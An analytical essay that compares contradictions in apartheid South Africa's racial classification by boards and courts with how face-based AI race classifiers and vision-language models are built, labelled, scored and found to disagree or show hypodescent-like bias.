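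When a case reached the judges, the board usually lost. In a 1967 legal article that Bowker and Star quote, Bamford counted ten reported cases on the merits of a reclassification, and the court had upheld the board in only one. Erasmus made a fuller count from the South African Law Reports and found 38 such appeals between 1956 and 1974. Individuals won 28 of them, 21 of 24 before 1970 but only seven of 14 in the 1970s. The drop is probably due to a 1969 law that required people to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

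In the reported cases, boards and judges regularly reached opposite conclusions, though they applied the same Act and often considered the same evidence. The figures above do not mean that the boards were wrong in three-quarters of all their cases, because the Law Reports print judgments that set a precedent, and people with weak cases or little money were less likely to sue. Erasmus also searched the index of the Transvaal court and found 27 cases, of which 14 had set precedents. In some of the others, the government had settled or decided not to oppose the appeal.

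Officials disagreed most plainly about how to judge general acceptance. One board required a person to meet all nine of its conditions to count as accepted by white people. These included living among white people, mixing with them socially, talking like them and using public transport as a white person "without suspicion or question". The ninth condition was to cut off any relatives who were not unquestionably white. In 1967 judges ruled that failing one condition did not settle the matter and that the board should have considered the person's life as a whole.

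Board members also disagreed among themselves. In the case that Mr Justice Snyman decided in December 1961, the census and the parents' marriage certificates had recorded the family as white. The board had doubts about some of the family and ruled, by two votes to one, that people accepted the family as a whole as Coloured. *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White* reports that Snyman found this had not been proved.

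*De Bruin v. Secretary for the Interior* (1973), in the South African Law Reports, shows how much weight a board could give to a face. The appellant's grandmother and her Coloured husband, Jeremiah de Bruin, had raised him, and nobody knew who his father was. The board looked at him first, decided that he looked like a Bantu and told him to prove that he was not one. When his step-aunt testified that she was officially Coloured, the chairman told her that this "should actually be wrong", because she looked Bantu too. The board also concluded from the appellant's face that his father could only have been a Bantu.

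The judge, Cillié, thought the board should have drawn the opposite conclusion from its own witnesses. Two of them looked Bantu to the board but were officially Coloured, so a person who looked Bantu could be Coloured. Cillié classified the appellant as Coloured, but on weak evidence. The evidence about ancestry came mainly from Jeremiah, who was seventy, had trouble with his memory and had said several times that his wife was a Bantu. The court was more careful than the board, but it had no better way of knowing what race the man "really" was.

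Boards and courts could disagree about what was obvious. In *Pinkey v. Race Classification Board* (1972), a Supreme Court of South Africa case, the Secretary for the Interior had classified Lawrence Pinkey as Chinese. The board found that he was obviously white in appearance but refused to classify him as White because he had admitted to Coloured descent. The provincial court found him neither obviously white nor obviously not white. The Appellate Division held that he had excluded himself from classification as White by stating that his father was half French and half Chinese, and it left the question of his looks unsettled. Its ruling came ten years after he lodged his objection.

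Judges contradicted one another about ancestry as well. In 1956 one judge held that a man with mostly native ancestry was Native even if he had spent his whole life among Coloured people. In another case that year, a judge held that only a "full-blooded" native was Native by descent, and that general acceptance decided the remaining cases. Administrative decisions also conflicted. In 1955 the Director of Census told a child welfare organisation that children with one African parent were to be classified as African. In May of that year the appeal board ruled that a man with a European father and an African mother was Coloured.

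Sometimes the records conflicted. A Mr Le Kubie received a Bantu reference book in 1958 and a Coloured identity card in 1961, and kept both until his lawyers returned the book in 1965. Ebrahim Shaboodien learned in 1961 that he was officially Indian. Six years later a court struck down the definitions of the Coloured subgroups as "void for vagueness", because one person could belong to more than one of them. This also voided his classification, until new legislation revived it retroactively. When he objected in 1970, the Secretary told him he was too late. The judges in the Supreme Court of South Africa's *Sekretaris van Binnelandse Sake v. Shaboodien* (1971) disagreed about whether he was. Two reasoned that he could not have known in 1961 of a valid classification that did not yet exist, while a third thought he had known of it since that year.

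The government responded to the litigation by changing the law. The Press' newspaper report *S.A. Bill Opposed* (1967) described that year's amendment as an attempt to halt the increasing flow of appeals. An opposition member, L.G. Murray, objected in the House of Assembly that most people's classifications would still never be final.

### Contradictions outside the courtroom

Officials sometimes assigned members of the same family to different races. Horrell recorded twins, one officially Coloured and the other African. Bowker and Star quote the case in a single line, without names or a date. Twins have the same ancestors and usually the same upbringing, so descent and acceptance are unlikely to explain the split. Either an official relied on small differences in their appearance, or two officials disagreed. Horrell's survey for 1955–56 describes in more detail an eighteen-year-old who had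 attended a Coloured school and wanted to become a teacher. Officials classified his brother as Coloured and him as African. He could not continue his education, because he spoke no African language and no African school would admit him. He appealed his classification and won.

Officials gave the Cape Town jazz musician Vic Wilkinson five racial classifications during his life. He was the son of a Coloured man and a white woman, and was classified first as White and later as Coloured. Officials changed his race twice more as he married women of different races and moved to different neighbourhoods. When he was fifty, they reclassified him and his Asian wife, Farina, as Coloured, which allowed them to live together with their children. These changes had little to do with his face. When race depends on social acceptance, a new marriage or neighbourhood is new evidence, so even careful officials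 could have reclassified him more than once.

Sandra Laing's appearance conflicted with her parentage. Her parents were White, but in 1966, when she was ten, her boarding school in Piet Retief expelled her because of her brown skin, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. She could then live legally with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents took the case as far as the Supreme Court, and after two years officials reclassified her as White. The 1967 rule that a child of two White parents was White had probably settled her legal status by then, but white parents still did not want her at school with their children. In 1983 a newspaper reported that she had lived with a black man and had applied to be reclassified again so that the relationship would be legal.

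Two white girls whose skin darkened for medical reasons remained officially White because their parents were, but the change affected how schools and classmates treated them. Jane-Anne Pepler was fifteen when surgeons removed her adrenal glands. Her skin and hair soon turned from fair to dark brown, and some of her school friends shunned her. The other girl developed Addison's disease, a disorder of the same glands, as an infant, and no white school would accept her.

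In 1983, a nurse found a baby, Lize Venter, on the steps of a Johannesburg hospital. Officials had almost nothing but her appearance to go on, because she had no known parents and nobody had yet accepted her as a member of any race. The *Rand Daily Mail* wrote that a flat nose and wavy hair "could decide her fate". This was probably as close as the system came to classifying a person by face alone.

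Schools also contradicted the register. Graham Watson's *Passing for White* (1970), which Bowker and Star summarise, studies Colander High School in suburban Cape Town. It was one of many "buffer schools", nominally white schools that admitted light-skinned children whom the school board's minutes called "slightly coloured". Until 1963 the provincial head of schools did not have to follow the Director of Census, so a white school could reject a dark-skinned child whose parents both had white identity cards. Colander's committee turned away twenty children, seven because one or both parents failed to appear and the rest mainly because of how they looked. The school normally told parents that it was full, so those who did not know the real reason had little ground for appeal, though parents who did appeal often won.

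Staff at such schools also helped people to pass as white. The schools needed pupils, some principals sympathised with the families, and few white people wanted to tell someone that they were not white. Watson described how people used this reluctance by finding a job reserved for white people where nobody was strict about identity cards, then moving to a mixed neighbourhood and joining white churches and associations. After some years they had the history of acceptance they needed for a white card. Staff at one hospital put an unconscious woman who looked neither clearly European nor clearly Coloured in a side ward by herself, but officials applying the Population Registration Act could not avoid choosing a race.

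### Strict categories and loose resemblance

Bowker and Star explain these contradictions by distinguishing two kinds of category. An "Aristotelian" category is defined by a list of conditions that each thing either meets or doesn't. A "prototypical" category works by resemblance to a typical member, so a sparrow is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Apartheid law needed Aristotelian categories, but the Act's wording was too vague to define them. Officials, judges and tram conductors instead compared people with their own idea of a typical White, Coloured or African person, and treated the result as if it had come from a strict definition.

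Bowker and Star argue that mixing formal categories with loose resemblance favoured those in power, who could invoke either. Sandra Laing's school judged her by her looks while she was still officially classified as White. In De Bruin's case, the chairman of the board doubted a witness's official classification because of her face, although the same kind of official had classified her.

Officials could also turn a loose description into a strict category decades later. Before apartheid, they sometimes wrote "mixed" on a birth certificate, in some cases meaning only that one parent was, for example, a Swedish immigrant and the other an Afrikaans-speaking white person. Under apartheid, someone could lose their official race because of that word. SAHA retells a 1958 newspaper interview with a Cape Town railwayman who had worked since 1923 in a grade reserved for Europeans. In 1952, two men from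 the railways told him to resign or accept a lower grade. He then found the word "mixed" on his birth certificate, though nobody seems to have established what the clerk had meant by it. He resigned, and his wife divorced him.

Judging by loose resemblance to a type explains the disputes about faces well, but other contradictions had different causes. The board lost in court over general acceptance because it was too strict. It had turned a loose idea into nine fixed conditions, and the judges told it to return to an overall impression. Wilkinson's race changed because the law tied it to the people he associated with, and Shaboodien's legal trouble came from retroactive legislation. Bowker and Star concentrate on extreme cases, but for most South Africans, resemblance to a type gave the same answer whoever was judging. Loose resemblance therefore produced contradictions only for people who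 fit none of the types well, and under the Act most of those people were on the edges of the Coloured category.

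## How does a model assign a race to a face?

South African officials compared people with types that nobody had written down. A race classifier also works by resemblance, but it gets its types from labelled photographs. Developers choose a list of categories, collect photographs of faces and have people assign each face to a category. They then train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, to reproduce those decisions. Given a new face, the network scores each category, a formula converts the scores into percentages, and the program reports the category with the highest percentage.

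Most of the human judgement goes into the early steps, and two older datasets show how differently developers have handled them. UTKFace, which Crawford and Paglen compared with apartheid's categories, dates from 2017. FairFace, from 2019, sorts 108,501 faces into seven groups. Researchers still use both to train and test models. (The classifier called FairFace is a network trained on the dataset of that name.)

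### Choosing the categories and the pictures

In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) started from the US Census Bureau's categories: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They knew that many people regard Latino as an ethnicity, but they treated it as a race that one can judge from a face. They also separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because, they said, these groups "look clearly distinct". The rating experiment in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* later contradicted this assumption for some of the groups.

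Kärkkäinen and Joo found very few pictures of Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, so they dropped both categories. They also considered measuring skin colour instead of race, but decided against it because measured colour changes with the lighting and, in their data, did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones.

UTKFace puts some of the groups that FairFace labels separately into a catch-all category, "Others". Its documentation, as quoted in a student report from CU Boulder, gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples. A photograph of an Iranian man could therefore be correctly labelled "Others" in UTKFace and "Middle Eastern" in FairFace.

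A network learns a separate score for "Others" from the faces that carry that label, and it returns "Others" only when that score is the highest. A face unlike any in the training pictures can therefore end up in any category. Apartheid officials, by contrast, assigned the Coloured category by elimination.

The choice of pictures matters too. According to Kärkkäinen and Joo, some datasets, including UTKFace, relied on web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return mostly stereotypical faces. They took their own pictures mainly from a large public collection of Flickr photographs. They labelled a random sample of 7,125 faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, then used the estimates to decide how many to take from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe. This balanced the categories, but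 it also means the setting of a picture may hint at its label.

### Who labels the faces

For FairFace, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, labelled each face. If at least two gave the same answer, that became the label. If all three differed, three new workers labelled it, and if they did not agree either, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a network on the labels, ran it on the same pictures and rechecked by hand every label that differed from the network's output.

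If two workers label a face Latino and one labels it White, its label becomes Latino, and the network trains on that label as if all three had agreed. South African boards also decided by majority, but a court could review the case.

Discarding the most disputed faces removed some borderline cases from both the training and the test pictures. Accuracy figures from FairFace are therefore probably somewhat higher than a model would achieve on unfiltered faces. The final check also could not catch mistakes that the workers and the network had both made.

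UTKFace relied on people even less. AICIP, the research group that released it, writes that an algorithm called DEX estimated the age, gender and race labels and that a human annotator double-checked them. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page presents DEX as a method for estimating how old a person looks, so it is unclear how DEX produced race labels. If the annotator saw DEX's labels first, they may have kept doubtful ones that seemed acceptable.

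No one asked the people in the pictures their race in either case. Later users sometimes overlook this. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), a study of bias in vision-language models, describes FairFace's race categories as "self-identified". A reader who believed that would take a high score on FairFace to mean that a model agrees with people's own accounts of their race. Similarly, in the South African register, a census-taker's impression became a person's official race.

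FairFace's labels record what race a few strangers took someone to be. This makes them closer to what the Act called general acceptance than one might expect of a system that only looks at faces. Jan de Klerk wanted acceptance judged by strangers' impressions in David Song's case. The labels don't reflect acceptance by friends, neighbours or employers.

### What agreement between annotators shows

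Researchers often support their labels by showing that annotators agree. The simplest measure is the share of faces to which two people give the same label, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

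Suppose two annotators label 100 faces. Each calls 50 of them White, 30 Asian and 20 Latino, and they agree on 80. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 38 faces (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68.

Now suppose that each annotator calls 90 faces White and 10 Asian, and that they again agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the faces, so kappa is about −0.11. All 80 shared answers are "White". The two never agree that a face is Asian, which the 80% agreement rate alone does not show.

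For real photographs, kappa tends to be moderate. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label nearly 200 million pictures of people from a web dataset. They used seven groups much like FairFace's, plus "unclear". Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures. The kappa between the two people was 0.654, and the average kappa between a person and the classifier was 0.638, so the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. If the seven groups were about equally common, both figures would mean that the labels matched on roughly 70% of the faces. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective.

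Higher agreement between annotators would not make a race label a fact about the person. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) built *SynPain*, a set of artificial faces for research on detecting pain. They had an image generator draw people from descriptions that mostly named a nationality, such as "Nigerian" or "Dutch", and sorted the results into five racial groups. Two annotators who labelled the faces reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.92 on race, even though the faces belonged to no real person.

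The people in these pictures don't exist, so they have no ancestors, official record or view of their own race for the annotators to detect. The annotators agreed because they shared an idea of what members of each group look like, and the image generator had learned to produce much the same appearances from its training pictures. Agreement was probably also higher because the generator drew typical faces and the list left out Latino and Southeast Asian people.

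Kappa is useful because a low value is a warning that a face isn't enough to determine someone's race. But even a high value cannot show that the annotators' labels match how people identify or how they are recorded in a register.

### From pixels to an answer

Once the pictures have labels, training can begin. For FairFace, a program first found the face in each picture and cropped the image around it. A network with 34 layers then processed the crop. Such a network receives a picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. Early layers usually respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. An official might have looked at the nose or the hair, but a network's developers don't specify which features it should use, and they often can't say which ones it relies on. For each category, the last layer multiplies the results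 by a set of learned weights and adds them up to give a score.

The scores have no natural scale, so the network converts them with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, and $p_i$ is its share of the total after each score has become a power of $e$ (about 2.718). Take a classifier with four categories and a face that fits none of them well:

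| Category | Score | e to the power of the score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.2 | 3.32 | 35% |
| Black | 1.0 | 2.72 | 28% |
| Asian | 0.1 | 1.11 | 12% |
| Indian | 0.9 | 2.46 | 26% |
| Total | | 9.60 | 100% (before rounding) |

The program reports "White", although it gave the other categories 65% in total. If it shows only the winning label, a user cannot distinguish this face from one that scored 99% for White. The program must choose one of its racial categories for every face unless developers give it another option. They can set a minimum percentage below which it gives no answer, or train it to recognise an additional category such as the "unclear" of Girrbach and colleagues.

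Showing all the percentages helps, but they don't show how well the categories fit the face. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising or lowering every score in the table by ten points would not change the percentages. A face that strongly resembles all four types can therefore produce the same output as a face that resembles none.

The list of categories affects the answer too. Suppose the classifier had a fifth category, Latino, with a score of 1.3, and the other scores stayed the same. Latino would get 28% and White would fall to 25%, so the program would report "Latino". In practice, the developers would have to retrain the network, which would change the other scores. Still, "White" in the table means only that White scored highest among the four options.

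Training uses the same percentages. If the face in the table were a training picture that annotators had labelled Indian, the network would have given that label only 26%. The training procedure would adjust the weights to raise the Indian score and lower the other three, White most of all because it had the highest percentage of the three. After many such adjustments, the percentages come to reflect how often annotators gave each label to similar faces. At best, then, "35% White" means that annotators labelled about 35 in 100 similar faces White, and it does not estimate the person's ancestry.

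### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can also assign a race to a face, without a dedicated race classifier. The best-known model of the type that matches pictures with captions is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, as Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*. CLIP turns a picture and a text each into a list of numbers, and its training made the two lists similar when the picture and the text belonged together.

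To classify a picture with such a model, a user writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a [class name]". The program then picks the caption whose list of numbers is most similar to the picture's, as *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes. To change the categories, the user only has to write new captions.

The other type answers questions. In LLaVA, for example, one part turns the picture into numbers, a small connecting layer converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested several models by showing each one a face with a multiple-choice question that listed FairFace's seven categories as options A to G, and telling it to reply only with the letter of the best answer.

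This instruction turns a model that could explain in a paragraph why the answer is uncertain into a forced-choice classifier. A language model also uses softmax to choose among all the words and symbols it can write. Six of the models tested were diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer instead of writing it from left to right. In every run on 1,988 pictures, all six chose one of the seven categories for each picture.

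These general models learned about race without hired annotators, mostly from pictures and text on the web, where people had described faces for their own purposes and without a shared list of categories. The user supplies the list later, when writing the question. Because no one defined what the racial terms should mean, these models resemble the officials who relied on common sense more than FairFace does. Developers can also train a general model further on labelled faces, as *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) did with Google's PaliGemma, and the model's answers then depend partly on those labels.

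### How accurate are the models?

Accuracy is the share of test pictures to which a model gives the same label as the dataset. It means little unless the reader knows which categories were used and where the labels came from. The table gives the best result from each of several recent tests. One of them, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), compared general vision-language models with classifiers trained on FairFace for the study.

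| Test | Categories | Source of the test labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atabuzzaman and Thomas, general models | FairFace's seven | Crowd workers | 69.3% |
| Tan and colleagues, general models | FairFace's seven | Crowd workers | 66.9% |
| Tan and colleagues, trained classifiers | FairFace's seven | Crowd workers | 68.4% |
| Girrbach and colleagues, trained classifier | Seven similar groups and "unclear" | Three vision-language models, when unanimous | 87.4% |
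| Sony and colleagues, small classifier on a general model's features | Caucasian Latin, East Asian, African American, Asian Indian | Majority of three annotators | 95.8% |

On FairFace, the best models' answers match the label for about two faces in three, but general-purpose models vary widely. Tan and colleagues measured 66.9% for LLaVA-1.6, 57.4% for CLIP and 56.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Atabuzzaman and Thomas's weakest model scored 24%, compared with 14% for random guessing. Their best, InternVL2.5, scored 69.3% on loosely cropped pictures but 61.8% when the crop left little besides the face, which suggests that it also used the hair, clothing or background.

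FairFace's labels may partly explain why a general model nearly matched classifiers trained specifically on them. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, two people agreed on roughly 70% of faces, and no model can consistently reproduce labels that depend on which workers happened to see a picture. That figure is only loosely comparable to FairFace, because the study used different pictures and FairFace had already discarded its most disputed ones. None of these tests included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may score higher but would be tested against the same labels.

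Girrbach and colleagues tested their classifier on faces that models already agreed about, so its 87.4% in the table doesn't show that it is much better than other classifiers. They collected pictures whose captions contained words associated with each group, had three vision-language models label them, and kept a picture for training or testing only if all three models gave the same answer. When two people labelled a separate sample, the classifier matched them only about as often as they matched each other. Girrbach and colleagues themselves warn that automatic labelling can turn passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth".

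The figure of almost 96% needs the most care because it comes from a classifier trained to predict race, although the benchmark's title includes "zero-shot", which means without training for the task. Sony and colleagues trained this small classifier on race labels and the numerical description of each face from a vision-language model, DeepSeek-VL2. They did not test whether any model could answer a question about race in words to get this figure.

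The four categories were also very unequal in size. Caucasian Latin made up 76.0% of the dataset, so a program that always answered "Caucasian Latin" would score 76.0%. Some models in the benchmark seem to have done no better. The features of SAM, a model built to outline objects in pictures, gave exactly 76.00% with three of the five types of small classifier.

FairFace's categories are roughly equal in size, so always giving the same answer would score only about 14%. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score a model covers. The best result on FairFace covers (69.3 − 14.3) / (100 − 14.3), or 64%. The best result on four classes, where the baseline is 76.0%, covers (95.8 − 76.0) / (100 − 76.0), or 83%. On this measure, the gap between the two results shrinks from 27 percentage points to 19.

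The categories could account for most of the remaining gap. "Caucasian Latin" combines people whom FairFace divides between White and Latino, so confusing those two doesn't count as an error. The list also has no separate category for Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern people. Results from Kärkkäinen and Joo show how much merging categories can raise accuracy. On pictures from three outside sources, their classifier correctly labelled 76% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces. Merging the two categories into "Asian" raised accuracy to 88% without improving the classifier, because confusing one with the other no longer counted as a mistake.

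To compare a seven-class model with a four-class one fairly, a researcher would have to run both on the same pictures, merge the seven classes into the four, and check both models' answers against the same labels.

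## Do models make the errors the record would lead one to expect?

The South African contradictions mostly involved people on the edges of the Coloured category. If race classifiers fail in the same way, five things should happen:

- Errors gather at the borders between categories and in leftover categories.
- Different classifiers disagree about the same person, as boards and courts did.
- Close relatives sometimes receive different labels, like the twins whom officials registered as Coloured and African.
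- A change in someone's appearance changes the label. Jane-Anne Pepler's parentage kept her officially White after her skin darkened, but a model does not know who a person's parents are.
- Errors run more in one direction than the other, like the unrequested reclassifications of 1968, which were all to less privileged groups.

### Reading a confusion matrix

An accuracy figure doesn't show which faces a model gets wrong or what it calls them instead. A confusion matrix, a table that sets the model's labels against the reference labels, shows both. In this invented example, a model has labelled 300 faces, 100 from each of three groups:

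| Annotators' label | Model: White | Model: Latino | Model: Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| Latino | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Black | 2 | 8 | 90 |

The numbers on the diagonal, 85, 45 and 90, count the faces for which the model matches the label. They add up to 220, so the accuracy is 73%. But the model matches the label for only 45 of the 100 Latino faces. It calls 40 of the others White, while it calls only 12 White faces Latino. Another model could have the same accuracy and make the opposite errors.

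### Where the errors gather

Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested six diffusion models and three standard models on FairFace, using 284 pictures from each of the dataset's seven groups. They gave each model every face in a tight crop, which showed little else, and in a loose crop, which kept some of the background.

InternVL2.5 was the most accurate model on the loose crops, with 69.3% accuracy. On those crops, it matched the label for at least 90% of the Black and East Asian faces, 80% of the White faces and 70% of the Indian faces, but for 58% of the Middle Eastern faces, 54% of the Latino faces and 42% of the Southeast Asian faces. None of the nine models exceeded 54% on Latino or Southeast Asian faces with either crop. On the tight crops, the diffusion model MMaDA-MixCoT matched the label for none of the 568 faces in those two groups.

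The paper also reports which labels four of the models gave instead. The table shows each model's most common answer on the tight crops.

| Annotators' label | LLaVA-1.5 | LaViDa-Dream | LaViDa-LLaDA | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Indian, 73% | East Asian, 40% | Indian, 64% | Indian, 35% |
| Latino | White, 37% | East Asian, 63% | Indian, 37% | Indian, 35% |
| Middle Eastern | White, 45% | East Asian, 44% | White, 35% | White, 38% |
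| Southeast Asian | East Asian, 73% | East Asian, 84% | East Asian, 42% | White, 33% |

Some of these errors are between similar categories, as one would expect, such as calling Southeast Asian faces East Asian. But LaViDa-Dream also labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, a mistake few people would make. Atabuzzaman and Thomas accept that FairFace's labels are ambiguous for some groups, but they point out that ambiguous labels would lead every model to err in the same direction, and these models erred in different directions.

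That argument is sound, but the strangest errors may have little to do with race. "East Asian" was option A in the multiple-choice question, and the paper does not mention shuffling the options, so LaViDa-Dream may have picked the first option more often in uncertain cases. The paper's separate tests on birds and dogs are some evidence against this, since reversing the options there usually changed accuracy by three points or less.

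*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found in a rating experiment that people also confuse some of the same groups. Nineteen volunteers gave their first impression of 300 artificial faces, 50 for each of six groups. An image generator had made each face from a prompt that named a race, and the study counted that race as the right answer. The volunteers chose it for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. They called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and called Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

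The study then looked inside the FairFace classifier. Before it scores the categories, the network turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar faces get similar lists. For each pair of groups, the study divided the distance between the two groups' average embeddings by the typical spread within the groups:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{d(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}}$$

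Here $\mu_i$ is the average embedding of group $i$, $d$ is the distance between two averages, and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the faces in group $i$ around their average. The groups are clearly separate when the value is well above 1 and overlap when it is well below 1. The values were 5.96 to 7.02 between White, Black and Asian faces, but only 0.11 to 0.48 between Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces.

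The paper cites these two results as evidence that nobody can reliably tell the three groups apart by looking. But the results are not independent, since FairFace's network was trained on human annotators' labels. The pictures are also part of the problem, because two of the image generators produced Indian faces that closely resemble Latino ones, as the paper notes. On FairFace's real photographs, two of the models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested matched the label for 76% of Indian faces, so at least that group is easier to recognise than the artificial faces suggest.

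The evidence on leftover categories is thinner, because FairFace doesn't have one. For its main analysis, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". This removed errors among the three groups, but not errors between them and White. FairFace labelled only 70% of the faces generated from prompts for a happy White person as White. It hardly ever confused White and Asian faces, so most of the remaining 30% probably went to "Others". None of these studies compared a true leftover category, such as the one in UTKFace, with the named categories in the same list.

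### Do classifiers agree about the same person?

Khan and Fu tested this in 2021 by training the same type of network on each of four datasets, using the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, and then having every network label the faces in all four. The network trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels on BFW pictures it had not seen, but only 72% on average in the other three datasets. The network trained on FairFace dropped from 86% to 81%.

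The networks may have disagreed only because each one's training data lacked the kinds of faces found in the other datasets. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a network on each third. For three of the four datasets, the predictions of these networks agreed more than those of the networks trained on the four whole datasets, although the networks trained on thirds had far fewer training faces. This supports Khan and Fu's view that each dataset has its own rules for assigning race, but the thirds of a dataset also share a style of picture, which could account for some of the extra agreement.

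Khan and Fu's next test helps show whether the networks disagree because of bad pictures or borderline people. Two of the datasets, BFW and RFW, include several photographs of each person. Someone with 25 photographs gets 100 labels from the four networks, and if 90 of these are "White", the networks agree strongly about that person. Khan and Fu found that disagreement was concentrated on particular people, whose photographs repeatedly drew conflicting labels, while other people received nearly the same label every time. Disagreement caused mainly by blur or poor lighting would have been spread thinly over many people.

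Khan and Fu also collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch, a people of western South Asia. With only 27 to 49 pictures per group, the exact values are unreliable, but the gaps are wide. Khan and Fu think the datasets encode stereotypes. For example, most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so datasets built largely from American pictures may contain few faces like those of Ethiopians.

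Newer models still give different labels to the same faces. LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA had the same training procedure and use the same component to process pictures, but they have different language models. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's results, LaViDa-Dream labeled 82% of the Latino faces East Asian or Black, while LaViDa-LLaDA labeled 61% of the same faces Indian or White. These shares add up to 143%, so the two models must have given different labels to at least 43% of the Latino faces.

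Some researchers discard such cases. Girrbach and colleagues kept only pictures that three models labelled the same way, and only if the label fit the keyword used to find the picture. A picture found with the word "India", for example, was kept only if all three models labelled it South Asian.

### Relatives and changed faces

There seems to be no published test of whether race classifiers give close relatives different labels, but they probably do sometimes. A classifier labels each picture separately, with nothing like the South African descent rules to keep relatives in the same group. If its only labels are "White" and "Latino", a girl who scores 51% for White and her sister who scores 49% will get different labels.

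A researcher could run the test on existing datasets of family photographs, which were made to train programs to recognise kinship. A classifier may give one person different labels in two photographs, so the test would have to show that labels differ more often between siblings than between photographs of the same person.

Evidence on changed appearance is also indirect, because no study seems to have tested models on photographs of the same people before and after a tan, an illness or a change of hair colour. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) measured how light people's skin appeared in different photographs. One person's values often varied by more than the average difference between people who called themselves Black and people who called themselves White. A classifier that relied heavily on skin tone would therefore be unstable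 even for people whose skin had not changed, but the study did not test any race labels.

The two crops that Atabuzzaman and Thomas used show that a label can change while the face stays the same. All nine models became more accurate when the picture included more than the face, and all nine improved on Latino faces. LLaVA-1.5 matched the label for 24% of the Latino faces in the tight crops and 52% in the loose ones, so at least 27% of those faces must have received a new label. Its accuracy on White faces fell from 80% to 62%, and six other models also did worse on White faces. (The paper's text credits MMaDA-MixCoT with an overall gain of 13.73 points from loose crops, but its table shows that this was the gain in labelling gender. For race, the gain was 0.75 points.)

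### Which way do the errors run?

Hypodescent is the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the less privileged of their parents' groups. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) looked for it in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They started with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which holds standardised photographs of American volunteers who had stated their own race. They blended the face of a Black, Asian or Latino person into the face of a White person of the same gender in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 such series for each combination of groups and gender, and at each step used CLIP to compare how well the two racial captions matched the picture.

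If CLIP were not biased toward either caption, it would choose each one for about half of the faces at the midpoint. The table gives the share of these faces for which it chose the minority caption.

| Blend | Women, 50% White | Men, 50% White | Women, 75% White | Men, 75% White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 89.1% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 11.1% |
| Latino and White | 75.8% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
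| Black and White | 69.7% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 10.8% |

CLIP leaned strongly towards the minority group for women. For men, it leaned slightly towards the minority group for Black and White blends and slightly away from it for the other blends. Wolfe and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one with human observers, which had found stronger hypodescent for men than for women.

CLIP leaned this way because the match with the caption "Black" fell steadily as a face became more White, while the match with "White" hardly changed and stayed close to the match with "person". CLIP therefore called a face White mainly when no other caption matched it well. This makes White somewhat like a leftover category in CLIP, the role that Coloured had in the Population Registration Act.

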